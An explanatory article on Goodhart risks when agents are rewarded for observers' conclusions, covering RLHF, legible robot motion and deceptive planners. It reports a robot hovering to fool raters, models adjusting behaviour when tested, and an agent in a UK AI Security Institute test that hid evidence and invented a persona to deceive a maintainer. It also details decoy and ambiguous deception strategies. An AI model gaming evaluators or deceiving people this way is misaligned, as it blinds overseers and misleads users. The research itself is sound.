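# Optimizing for human observers' inferences: Goodhart and manipulation risks

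## What it means to reward an agent for an observer's conclusions

Engineers sometimes reward an agent (any system that chooses actions) for what an observer concludes from its behavior. The observer is a person, or a model standing in for a person, who sees some of that behavior. A robot arm, for example, scores well if a bystander can tell early which cup it is reaching for, and a language model scores well if a human rater approves of its answer. Such rewards have legitimate uses, since people work better with machines whose behavior they can understand. The risk is that the agent can be rewarded when the observer's belief improves but the agent's conduct does not.

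OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, described an early case in which a simulated robot was meant to learn to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. The robot ended up holding its hand between the camera and the object without grasping anything, which looked to the evaluators like a successful grasp. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, which fixed this particular problem.

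The robot can "trick the evaluators", as the post puts it, without intending to. Agents trained this way start by moving randomly. Some of these movements happen to look like a grasp from the camera's position, people prefer the clips that show them, and training makes those movements more common.

### How approval becomes a reward

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. A reward is the number that training tries to make large. In an Atari game the score will serve, but nobody has a ready formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI post, warned that a simple hand-written reward will often produce behavior that scores well "without actually satisfying our preferences". They proposed to learn the reward from people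 instead. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it toward whatever a second network, the reward model, predicts will score well.
2. The system sends pairs of clips from this behavior, each one to two seconds long, to a human, who says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
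3. The reward model adjusts its numbers to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

Fitting needs a rule that links numbers to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give even odds, and a 2-point lead gives about an 88% chance. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

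The reward model exists because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could grade. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgments of clips of its behavior. The judgments took the evaluator less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice. Nobody looks at most of what the agent does, so the reward model predicts how much people would approve of it. With language models, people judge written answers instead of clips.

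The reward model is thus a proxy, a measure that substitutes for the thing one cares about. It substitutes for the rater's judgment, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the behavior. A favorable human judgment used this way is an approval proxy. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but new comparisons don't correct the rater's own mistakes. A perfect reward model of the people watching the robot hand would have correctly predicted that they liked the clips in which the hand grasped nothing.

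### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide notation that keeps the pieces apart. Write s for everything that happened and o for what the observer saw of it. The observer's belief, B(s | o), is the probability they give to s after seeing o. The true return, G(s), is how good the behavior was by the person's own values, given everything that happened. Then there is the return as it looks to the observer, which averages G over all the histories s′ that the observer thinks possible:

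G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′).

A designer might want any of three things:

- **The agent acts well.** G(s) is high.
- **The observer believes something true.** B puts most of its weight on what really happened, which brings G_obs(s) close to G(s).
- **The observer believes something favorable.** G_obs(s) is high.

An example with invented numbers shows how G_obs and true return can differ. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, but a real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object look identical on camera. A rater who sees that image is 90% sure it shows a grasp, so both behaviors have a G_obs of 0.9. Suppose also that the robot is still clumsy, and its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and visibly fail otherwise. Honest attempts then have an average G_obs of 0.54, while hovering is easy and gets 0.9 every time. Training on G_obs will therefore favor hovering,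 whose true return is 0, over honest attempts, whose average true return is 0.6.

With the white lines added, the two images no longer match, so the rater gives a hovering hand perhaps a 5% chance of being a grasp, and hovering earns 0.05. The fix worked by changing o, and the agent was still rewarded for the rater's approval.

| | Observer judges it good | Observer judges it bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acted well** | The hand grasps the object and the rater sees it. All three targets agree. | The hand grasps the object out of view. Good conduct, false belief, no approval. |
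| **Agent acted badly** | The hand hovers and the rater sees a grasp. Poor conduct, false belief, full approval. | The hand misses and the rater sees it miss. Poor conduct, true belief, no approval. |

Rewarding approval rewards every outcome in the left-hand column. Someone who cares only about conduct wants the outcomes in the top row, and someone who cares only about accurate beliefs wants those on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

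Most learning starts in the bottom right cell, because an untrained agent does badly and people can see it. Approval training pushes the agent out of that cell. The agent can learn the task and move to the top left, or it can learn to look as if it had and move to the bottom left. Both moves earn the same reward, so the agent tends to make the easier one. In the top right cell, an agent has done good work that people haven't seen, so it gains by showing it. That is often welcome, though it can go too far if showing the work takes more effort than it is worth.

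The table leaves out a case that the notation can express, in which an observer reaches the right overall verdict for the wrong reasons. G_obs then equals G even though B is mistaken about what happened. The mistake hardly matters for a single grade, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to act on the details.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern has a name, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. For an observer's judgment the reason is visible in a line of arithmetic:

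G_obs(s) = G(s) + [G_obs(s) − G(s)].

The first term is the quality of the conduct. The bracket is the observer's error. Raising either one raises approval.

Before training, the raters' judgment is a good guide. A hand that flails at random will rarely stop exactly on the line between camera and object, so a clip that looks like a grasp probably shows one. Training then reinforces whatever scores highest, including the rare positions that raters mistake for a grasp, and the agent repeats them. The raters are as good at judging each clip as before, but they now see many more of the clips that fool them.

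This is a tendency, and its strength depends on how much room the bracket leaves. Human approval can be a better measure than the alternatives. The OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing their own reward formula for the backflip and found the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human judgments. In some tasks, learning from human feedback even worked better than learning from the environment's own reward, and the researchers thought this was because the human had shaped the reward better than its programmer had. People can see whether a simulated figure has turned a backflip, but they could not see how far the hand was from the object.

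### Why designers want observers to read agents correctly

A designer could try to avoid these problems by ignoring what observers think. Few designers want to do that, because people who misunderstand a machine work badly with it and cannot correct it.

The everyday reason to reward an agent for an observer's conclusions is to help it work with people. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that such an agent needs at least an approximate model of the person's task and goals, and another of what the person believes the agent's task and goals are. The second model lets the agent behave as people expect, or explain itself when it has to do something surprising. The explanation has to suit the listener, just as a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. In robotics, much of this work concerns legibility, which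 is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's true goal from its behavior. All of these methods aim to shape people's beliefs, but they need not be dishonest. Sreedharan and colleagues add that an agent can also use the same mental models to lie and deceive, and they devote a chapter to how.

To correct a system, people also need accurate beliefs about it, including unflattering ones. An applicant whose loan was denied by a computer can contest the decision properly only if the explanation gives the real reasons. RLHF is also a correction procedure, and it stops working wherever the rater cannot tell a failure from a success.

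This also matters for safety, because developers judge whether a system will stay under control partly by watching it in tests. They learn little if the system behaves well only because it has worked out what the testers want to see. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in a lecture that November that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Good behavior during an evaluation may therefore be a weaker guide to behavior after release than developers would like.

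### The concern as Christiano puts it now

Christiano helped invent RLHF, so his current view of it carries some weight. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field's (2026) *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that September, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. By mid-November, he was describing the one-year risk as closer to 10% than to 1% in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

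According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, see RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people. Hinton argued that a system which produces "answers that humans like" may still not be pursuing the goals its makers intended. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks "in pursuit of misaligned goals correlated with reward". In the notation above, G_obs is one such goal. The arithmetic shows that training on approval creates an incentive to win approval, but not whether an agent trained this way comes to pursue approval for its own sake.

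The incentive can do damage by two routes, and they need different repairs.

One route is a wrong observer model, the agent's or designer's formal account of how the observer turns what they see into beliefs. The model can be wrong even if nobody benefits from the error. Sreedharan and colleagues cite early versions of Tesla's driving assistant, whose design seemed to assume that drivers could return to full alertness and take over the moment the system met something unforeseen. Drivers could not, and the failures were catastrophic. RLHF also makes assumptions about its observers. The 2017 algorithm assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. That is reasonable for slips, which average out over many comparisons. But the people who misjudged the robot hand all erred in the same direction, so more comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake. Standard RLHF also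 assumes that the rater sees everything that happened, which treats o and s as the same thing. Lang and colleagues base their analysis on dropping that assumption.

In the other route, the agent gains from an observer's false belief. The observer model may be entirely accurate here, which makes things worse, because an agent that can predict how a rater will interpret each camera angle can pick the most flattering one. Christiano's example at the lectures came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. As Field retells it, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second persona, which posed as a user of the product to vouch for the request. This is a clear case of a system changing a person's belief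 to get something, but it is weaker evidence about approval training because the maintainer was an obstacle to the task and wasn't grading it.

Correcting the observer model fixes a misunderstanding, but if the agent gets reward from that misunderstanding, the designer has to let the observer see more or reward something other than the observer's verdict. In 2017, adding a few white lines let the observer see enough. This gets harder as the work becomes too complex for people to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing a system is manageable while a human can read the record and judge it directly, and that the trouble begins with systems smarter than their overseers, where this check isn't available. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) to help for the next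 few generations of models. Beyond that, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

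## How a robot plans motion that reveals its goal, and what happens when it overdoes it

Robot motion is a good case for studying how an observer model fails, because the model can be written as one formula and researchers have tested its predictions on people.

When a robot and a person are clearing a table and two objects remain, the person can pick up one if they can tell early that the robot is reaching for the other. The quickest reach may not help them, because from a distance a straight path to one object looks much like a straight path to its neighbor. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa worked out how a robot could bend its path to make its goal clear. Later planners build on their method.

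Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legibility from predictability, which people often confuse. Legible motion helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to infer it, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. They compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, as a friend would expect, but they write more carefully when someone else must read the page. A robot's most predictable reach goes straight to the object, while its most legible reach may take a wider path.

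### From expected efficiency to a legibility score

The model is based on psychology research suggesting that people, including infants, interpret movement as an efficient attempt to reach a goal. A cost function C measures inefficiency, such as the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used the sum of squared velocities, which also favors a direct reach. The modeled observer expects the lowest-cost path to the goal and considers other paths exponentially less likely as C increases. A path's probability is therefore proportional to exp(−C), which is also its predictability score.

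Now suppose the observer has watched part of a path, from the start S to the current point Q. Write g for a possible goal (a different thing from the true return G) and V_g(Q) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to g. Bayes' rule then gives

P(g | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(g) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_g(Q)) / exp(−V_g(S)).

P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the best trip to g that includes the path so far with the best trip to g from the start. If the robot has hardly strayed from the best route to the cup, the cup is a likely goal. The formula is an approximation because it counts only the best path the robot might still take, while an exact calculation would add up all of them.

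The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, g*, over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration. The moment halfway through counts half as much as the first, and the last has zero weight because the hand has arrived and anyone can see the goal.

To find a high-scoring path, the planner starts with the most predictable one and calculates which small change would raise the score fastest. It makes that change and repeats the process many times, a method called gradient ascent. The path gradually bows away from the other object. Animators use the same technique, which they call exaggeration, but here it results from the mathematics without anyone programming it in.

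The most legible path depends on the scene. When three objects sit in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because veering to either side would suggest that the robot is heading for a neighboring object. If there is an obstacle nearby, the planner may move the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, if that makes it easier to tell which goal the robot is heading for.

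### A worked example

Take path length as the cost. The robot starts at (0, 0), its true goal is at (1, 3), the other goal is at (−1, 3), and the observer thinks both equally likely at first. The robot travels in a straight line to some point halfway up, then in another straight line to its goal. Both goals are equally far from the start, and the distance already covered is the same whichever goal the robot has. Those terms cancel, and only the remaining distances matter:

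P(true goal) = exp(−d_true) / (exp(−d_true) + exp(−d_other)).

The halfway point of the direct path is (0.5, 1.5). It is 1.58 from the true goal and 2.12 from the other, which gives the true goal a probability of 0.63. The table also includes two detours to the right.

| Halfway point | Modeled probability of the true goal | Length of the whole path | Probability if the observer also considers "neither goal" |
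|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5), the direct path | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.79 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| (4, 1.5) | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.18 |

The small detour makes the path 17% longer and the goal much clearer. The large detour doubles the length again but raises the probability by less than a tenth, and it still scores higher. Nothing in the score makes the robot stop there, because each step further right raises the probability slightly, although it can't pass 0.88 with this cost function.

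This happens because the distance already covered counts equally against both goals, so it cancels out when they are compared. When the robot wanders off to (4, 1.5), the observer model registers only that this would be an even stranger way to reach the left-hand goal than the right-hand one, whereas a person might wonder whether the robot is broken.

The last column assumes that the observer also considers the possibility that the robot is after neither goal. This possibility explains every path equally well, and its weight is an invented number, one twentieth of what a goal gets when the robot heads straight for it. The small detour still beats the direct path. At (4, 1.5), however, both goals explain the motion so badly that "neither" gets 79% of the probability, which makes the path that the original model rated best by far the worst.

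### Finding where to stop

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that optimizing the original score can take a robot arbitrarily far from what people expect. With two goals and their squared-velocity cost, moving any point on the path away from the other goal improves the score, and this stops being true only at infinity, where the cost is also infinite. The modeled probability is also no longer capped at 0.88. It approaches 1 as the robot moves sideways, because the difference between the squared distances to the two goals grows without limit.

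Their remedy was a "trust region", a limit β on the path's cost C. The planner can improve legibility freely while C stays below β. Once C reaches the limit, the planner can only make changes that don't raise it further. Finding the right value of β requires asking people, because the limit marks the point where the mathematical model of the observer stops matching real observers.

The researchers tested seven limits: a baseline that left no room for exaggeration, then 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt sure which goal it was. They scored more for a correct guess the earlier they made it, and 0 for a wrong one.

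Every limit from 20 upward scored higher than the straight path, and the average score was highest at 40. The researchers had expected the average to fall at higher limits, but it did not fall significantly, even at 320. This does not show that extreme exaggeration is harmless, because at high limits hardly anyone stopped the video in the middle. People guessed almost at once or waited until the dot arrived, so the scores could not show whether the middle of the motion had confused them.

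In a follow-up with a fixed stopping point, 90 people each saw the first half of a path, named a goal, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy and confidence were higher at 40 than at the baseline or at 320. People who saw the 320 path also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The evidence on confidence is weaker. The overall difference among the three paths had p = 0.03, and the direct comparison is described as significant but listed with p = 0.45, probably a misprint for 0.045.

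This is an example of Goodhart's law without deceptive intent. The robot was going to the goal its motion indicated, and a misunderstanding would not have helped it. (The same score would produce deceptive motion if a decoy replaced the true goal.) The legibility score is a proxy for a person's confidence in the robot's true goal. It tracked that confidence for modest detours, where people still compare the two goals much as the model assumes. But the score kept rising as detours grew larger, so the optimizer went beyond that range. The experimenters nearly made a similar mistake, because their first measure also missed the confusion.

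The limit works by keeping the planner where the model is roughly right, much as some methods of training language models limit how far training can move them from their starting point. It does not fix the model, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge. The value of 40 applies only to a dot on a flat screen with two goals, and they expect the right limit to vary with the user and with how ambiguous the scene is.

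### The same excess in newer planners

Over-optimization also occurs in planners that work quite differently. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) applies legibility to sequences of actions, such as the moves needed to stack blocks in a given order. Its program generates up to 200 plans that reach the goal and picks the one that best reveals the goal to a modeled observer. In some tasks, repeating a loop of actions could raise the legibility score without limit. With no penalty for length, the chosen block-stacking plans were about six times as long as the shortest ones and 2.4 times as legible by the model's measure.

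Considering more candidate plans increased length more than legibility. Across all nine tasks, going from 50 candidates to 200 raised average legibility from 1.31 to 1.54 times that of the shortest plan, but raised average length from 1.36 to 2.09 times. Penalizing length helped if the penalty was not too large. In a logistics task, a moderate penalty kept a 43% gain in legibility with plans only 17% longer, but a penalty ten times larger removed nearly all of the gain along with the extra length. These gains are in the score the optimizer used, and no people judged the plans, so it is unknown how legible people would find them.

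Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, found that their optimizer, too, produced more extreme paths the longer it ran, and they stopped it after 1,000 rounds for consistency. They focus on scenes with several observers who each see only part of the floor, which changes what counts as legible. In one simulation, the best path for an observer who sees everything happened to bypass the region where the actual observer was looking. It scored 0.333, below the straight line's 0.440. A path planned for the actual observer's view scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line, partly because staying in view meant moving toward the wrong goals.

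Yammanuru and colleagues also give each observer a weight, from +1 for someone the robot should inform to −1 for someone it should keep guessing. When the two kinds share a view, the robot can't inform one while keeping the other guessing. In one case, an unfriendly observer with a weight of only −0.25 watched the same area as a friendly one with a weight of +1, and the compromise path was less legible to the friendly observer than a straight line would have been (0.390 against 0.431). These results also come from simulated observers who follow the 2013 formula, so they have the same blind spot about strange motion.

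### Observers who expect different things

Limiting the cost C only helps if C describes what the observer expects, and that is hard to get right even for ordinary motion. In an experiment that recruited 432 people, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a direct reach with a more legible one for three characters: a dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out of the video. People identified the goal sooner and more reliably from the legible reach, though the effect was small. The direct reach matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB.

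The researchers then asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A robot that used one cost function for all five would misjudge what most of them expected, even before it exaggerated its motion.

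One response is to learn the observer model from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) note in *SLOT-V* that researchers usually build these models from intuition, then test the resulting motion by asking people to guess the goal. They propose training a neural network on the guesses. Since people can guess the goal of any path, even a clumsy one, the training data can include motions that a planner wouldn't already consider good.

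So far the network has learned only from labels generated by existing hand-built models. It imitates those models closely, but that doesn't show whether it would fit people better. The network also divides all its probability among the goals in the scene. Unless someone adds "neither" to the list, it will have the same trouble with a robot that appears to be malfunctioning.

### Choosing examples that teach an objective

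A robot can also try to convey its broader objective, such as how a self-driving car trades safety against speed. Passengers would like to know this so that a sudden brake doesn't frighten them. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car teach its objective by example. The car's objective is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to other cars, turning and changes of speed. An algorithm chooses traffic situations in which the car's best driving would lead a modeled observer to infer the right weights.

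Which examples teach best depends on how small a difference the observer can notice. A perfect reasoner needs only one well-chosen example, because every other set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues modeled observers who rule out a set of weights only when it would have produced a visibly different path. In a study with 161 participants after screening, examples chosen for this kind of observer taught people significantly better than the perfect reasoner's single example, but not significantly better than situations picked at random.

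The researchers found a reason in the pattern of mistakes. Participants who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but had never seen it slow down and merge behind, were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither maneuver. Although the examples were accurate, the selection misled these participants, who tended to assume the car always cut in.

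This risk is easy to create by accident. An algorithm that looks for the most informative examples will tend to pick situations where the car's driving style is clearest, and people then take those situations as typical. The number of examples in a set had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = 0.03). A count that added examples of the right maneuver and subtracted one-sided ones did correlate with performance (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised it after seeing the errors.

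They then changed the algorithm to show the remaining maneuvers once further examples added little information. Combined with the better observer model, this did better than random situations, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, before correcting for the number of tests). Covering every maneuver with randomly chosen examples was not enough.

All of this assumes that people work backward from behavior to a set of trade-offs. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) collected some direct evidence by teaching 39 people how two simple simulated robots behave. Some had to explain their predictions, and others had to correct a path that they knew was wrong. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly talked about costs and rewards, as the models assume. The rest mostly restated the task, described how confident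 they felt, or copied what they had seen.

Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting helped people remember the robots' behavior better a day later, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and none of the thesis's six hypotheses was supported. In pilot tests, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A designer who asked them whether they now understood the robot could therefore end up rewarding whatever reassured them.

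### Showing people what the robot thinks they want

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. The person chooses the target, so they need to see what the robot has guessed. If the robot's help doesn't make its guess clear, they keep steering even when the guess is right. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a legibility term to the robot's choice of each small movement. The term compares how likely a person would be to make that movement if they wanted the guessed target with how likely they would be to make it if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. Because the term scores one movement at a time, the robot can respond while the person is steering.

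Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through, the researchers paused and asked whether the robot had understood them. People said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderate legibility, and 99% with the strongest setting. The researchers also asked which target the robot had inferred, which is better evidence because a "yes" to the first question only records an impression. People got this right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, close to chance, compared with 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with the strongest setting.

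The strongest setting added little more. People found its motion more intuitive than the moderate version's (8.35 against 6.70 out of 10) but rated the collaboration about the same, and some thought the robot too assertive. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible help reduced steering effort by 27% but made the task 12% slower, or about a second. That is probably a good trade for the intended users, people with motor impairments.

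Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but the system also takes more control when it is confident, so the person may notice the error but find it harder to overrule the robot.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied robots heading for the wrong place. Sixty people supervised an arm that put colored shapes into matching holes, and pushed it back on course when they thought it was about to fail. The arm's planned success rate was either 25% or 75%, and it moved directly, legibly, or in a way that hid its destination. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgment of when to step in, although with ten people in each condition the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

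The style of motion did affect the corrections. Wang and colleagues report that when the motion was direct or legible, people stepped in about a second earlier for one level of competence than for the other, but that there was no such difference when the motion hid the destination. They also found that harder pushes tended to be more precise, and that for the arm they label incompetent, this link was weaker with legible motion than with direct motion. A robot that assumes hard pushes are precise would therefore be wrong more often when its motion was legible.

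It is less certain which robot people supervised better. According to the paper, people missed 11% of the necessary corrections for the incompetent arm and 3% for the competent one. However, the competent arm planned only 16 failures in 64 trials. If people had missed 3% of those, about 1% of the trials they left alone would have been failures, but the paper reports 7%. Swapping the two groups' labels would make the figures roughly consistent.

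## How the same observer model produces misleading behavior

A robot that can calculate which motion reveals its goal can also calculate which motion hides it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the goal-inference formula from the work on legible motion and reversed what the planner does with it. A legible planner looks for a path that makes the true goal, g*, seem as probable as possible. A deceptive planner looks for the path that minimizes

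∫ P(g* | path up to t) dt.

The modeled observer, the cost function and the step-by-step method of improving the path stay the same. This version counts every moment equally, while the legibility score counts early moments more. If both weighted every moment equally, they would be exact complements. Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility by replacing P in the legibility score with 1 − P, so any path's two scores add up to 1.

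Anyone who builds a legible planner has therefore built most of a deceptive one. Some deception is harmless or even welcome. Athletes feint all the time, and a therapy robot might trick a patient into pushing harder. The same observer model also lets a robot check whether a path not meant to deceive would still make an observer think it is heading for the wrong object.

### Three ways to hide a goal

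Dragan and colleagues first asked six people without special training to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, which had no eyes or face to mislead with. In 67% of cases they sent the dot on an exaggerated move toward the wrong goal before turning to the right one. In 14% the dot alternated between the goals, and in about 5% it kept both plausible for as long as possible. The researchers turned these three strategies into objectives for the planner:

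- The decoy strategy maximizes ∫ P(decoy goal | path up to t) dt. With two goals this is the same as minimizing the probability of the true one. With more goals, the planner must also choose which wrong goal to suggest.
- The switching strategy maximizes ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to t) dt, where σ(t) is a schedule that names the goal to suggest at each moment. The researchers' schedule went wrong, right, wrong, right, with a quarter of the motion for each.
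- The ambiguous strategy minimizes ∫ |P(true goal) − P(other goal)| dt, which holds the two probabilities as close together as possible.

The earlier example gives a sense of the sizes involved. The true goal is at (1, 3), the other is at (−1, 3), and the cost is again path length.

| Path | Halfway point | Modeled probability of the true goal | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible detour | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.79 | 3.7 |
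| Direct | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 1.5) | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Decoy | (−1.5, 1.5) | 0.21 | 5.0 |

The decoy path starts as the mirror image of the legible detour, but it is much longer because the robot still has to come back to its real goal. The decoy path is 59% longer than the direct path, compared with 17% for the legible path and only 4% for the ambiguous one. Dragan and colleagues note more generally that, when there are two possible goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception takes.

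### Whether people are fooled

To test the planner, the researchers compared its decoy path with a professional animator's path, a path typical of the untrained participants, and a straight line. Each of the 234 participants with usable data watched a single clip, which stopped at one of three moments, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Overall, all three deceptive paths fooled significantly more people than the straight line (p < 0.0001), and the planner did about as well as the animator.

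The effect wore off as the dot approached its real goal, and 65% of viewers picked that goal in the last clip of the planner's path. The deception that lasted longest was an untrained participant's idea. It had the dot hover around the wrong goal before moving on, and the planner's model does not represent hovering.

Another experiment, with 313 usable participants, compared the three strategies. The decoy fooled people most, as the model had predicted, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. The model also predicted that viewers of the ambiguous path would remain undecided, but many of them were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, even though it was moving straight up the middle.

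In a test with a real robot arm and 120 participants, the decoy again misled people more effectively than a direct reach. The decoy exploits the same expectation of efficiency that makes honest motion readable. Some of the participants it fooled gave explanations close to the observer model, saying that the arm's first move would have been "an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". When the arm later swung toward that other bottle, some explained the swing as an adjustment of the hand's angle.

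### Playing against the robot

In a further study, 12 people played a game against the physical robot. They had to guess which of two bottles it was about to grab and take that bottle first, scoring more for being fast. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third round.

Seven players thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the motion, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance to stretch out. Afterward, players rated the robot higher as an opponent and lower for trustworthiness, and both changes remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. They also rated it more engaging, but that change did not remain significant. The robot had broken no rule, and one player gave this as the reason his trust had not fallen. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could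 come from losing to the robot rather than from being deceived.

Deceiving someone repeatedly is harder. With two goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one gives the right one away to anybody who notices. The researchers treated this as a game in which the robot either tells the truth with a legible motion or lies with a decoy, and the person either trusts the motion or assumes the opposite. Whoever comes out ahead gets 1 point and the other loses 1:

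| | Robot is truthful | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts** | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
| **Person distrusts** | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

Suppose the robot lies with probability p. A person who always trusts it averages 1 − 2p points per round, and a person who always distrusts it averages 2p − 1. Unless p is one half, one of these is positive and the person has a winning strategy. At one half both are zero, and the person can do no better than guess. The robot's safest policy is therefore to mix truth and lies evenly and unpredictably. A person who knows this learns nothing from the robot's motions, even the truthful ones.

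The researchers tried this in six rounds with 51 usable participants. They stopped each motion halfway, asked for a guess, then showed the rest so people could learn from it. One group always saw decoys and another always saw ambiguous paths. For the third group, the robot made a misleading motion in the first round, when nobody expected it, and then followed the even mix, which produced three more misleading motions and two truthful ones.

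In the first round the decoy fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round the decoy had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path worked significantly better. Over all six rounds, lying first and mixing afterward caused significantly more wrong guesses than either constant strategy. People who saw the mixed strategy kept believing the robot, apparently because it sometimes told them the truth.

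The margin probably overstates the mixed strategy's advantage. With four lies in six rounds, people who trusted every motion would have been wrong 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for the ambiguous path. Dragan and colleagues expect the advantage over the ambiguous path to disappear in a much longer game.

### Planners that can reveal or conceal

The reversal also works for sequences of actions such as stacking blocks or following a recipe. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, assume an observer who knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but gets only coarse observations of its actions. A sensor might register that the gripper has lifted a block, but not which one. The observer tracks every state of the world that fits the observations so far. The robot knows what each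 action will let the observer see, so it can choose its actions to control what the observer believes.

A designer can then ask for a k-ambiguous plan, which reaches the true goal while leaving the observer with at least k possible goals, or a j-legible plan, which reaches it while leaving at most j. The same search algorithm finds both, and the designer changes only its stopping test and the estimate that guides it. The estimate favors actions that make the decoy goals also look nearly achieved when the plan should be ambiguous, and actions that make competing goals look far away when it should be legible. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a survey of this field, describes hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility, because the planner maximizes rather than minimizes the number of goals the observer considers possible.

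Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both clear and secretive behavior with a robot that adds sugar to a cup while being watched by a person who thinks it might be adding salt. To make its action clear, the robot asks the person to pass the labeled sugar, which gets their attention, and then pours it. To keep the recipe secret, it asks the person to stir something and meanwhile pours sugar from an unlabeled container. In the planner's model, the request to stir only makes the person inattentive.

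Concealment usually took longer. In the researchers' tests on standard planning puzzles, ambiguous plans averaged 9.3 observed steps for stacking blocks, compared with 6.9 for legible plans. For moving crates in a warehouse, the averages were 7.8 and 5.3. In a third puzzle, the two were almost equal. The extra steps were often time-wasting moves, such as picking up a block and putting it down again. Four of the 35 problems had no legible plan that met the researchers' requirement.

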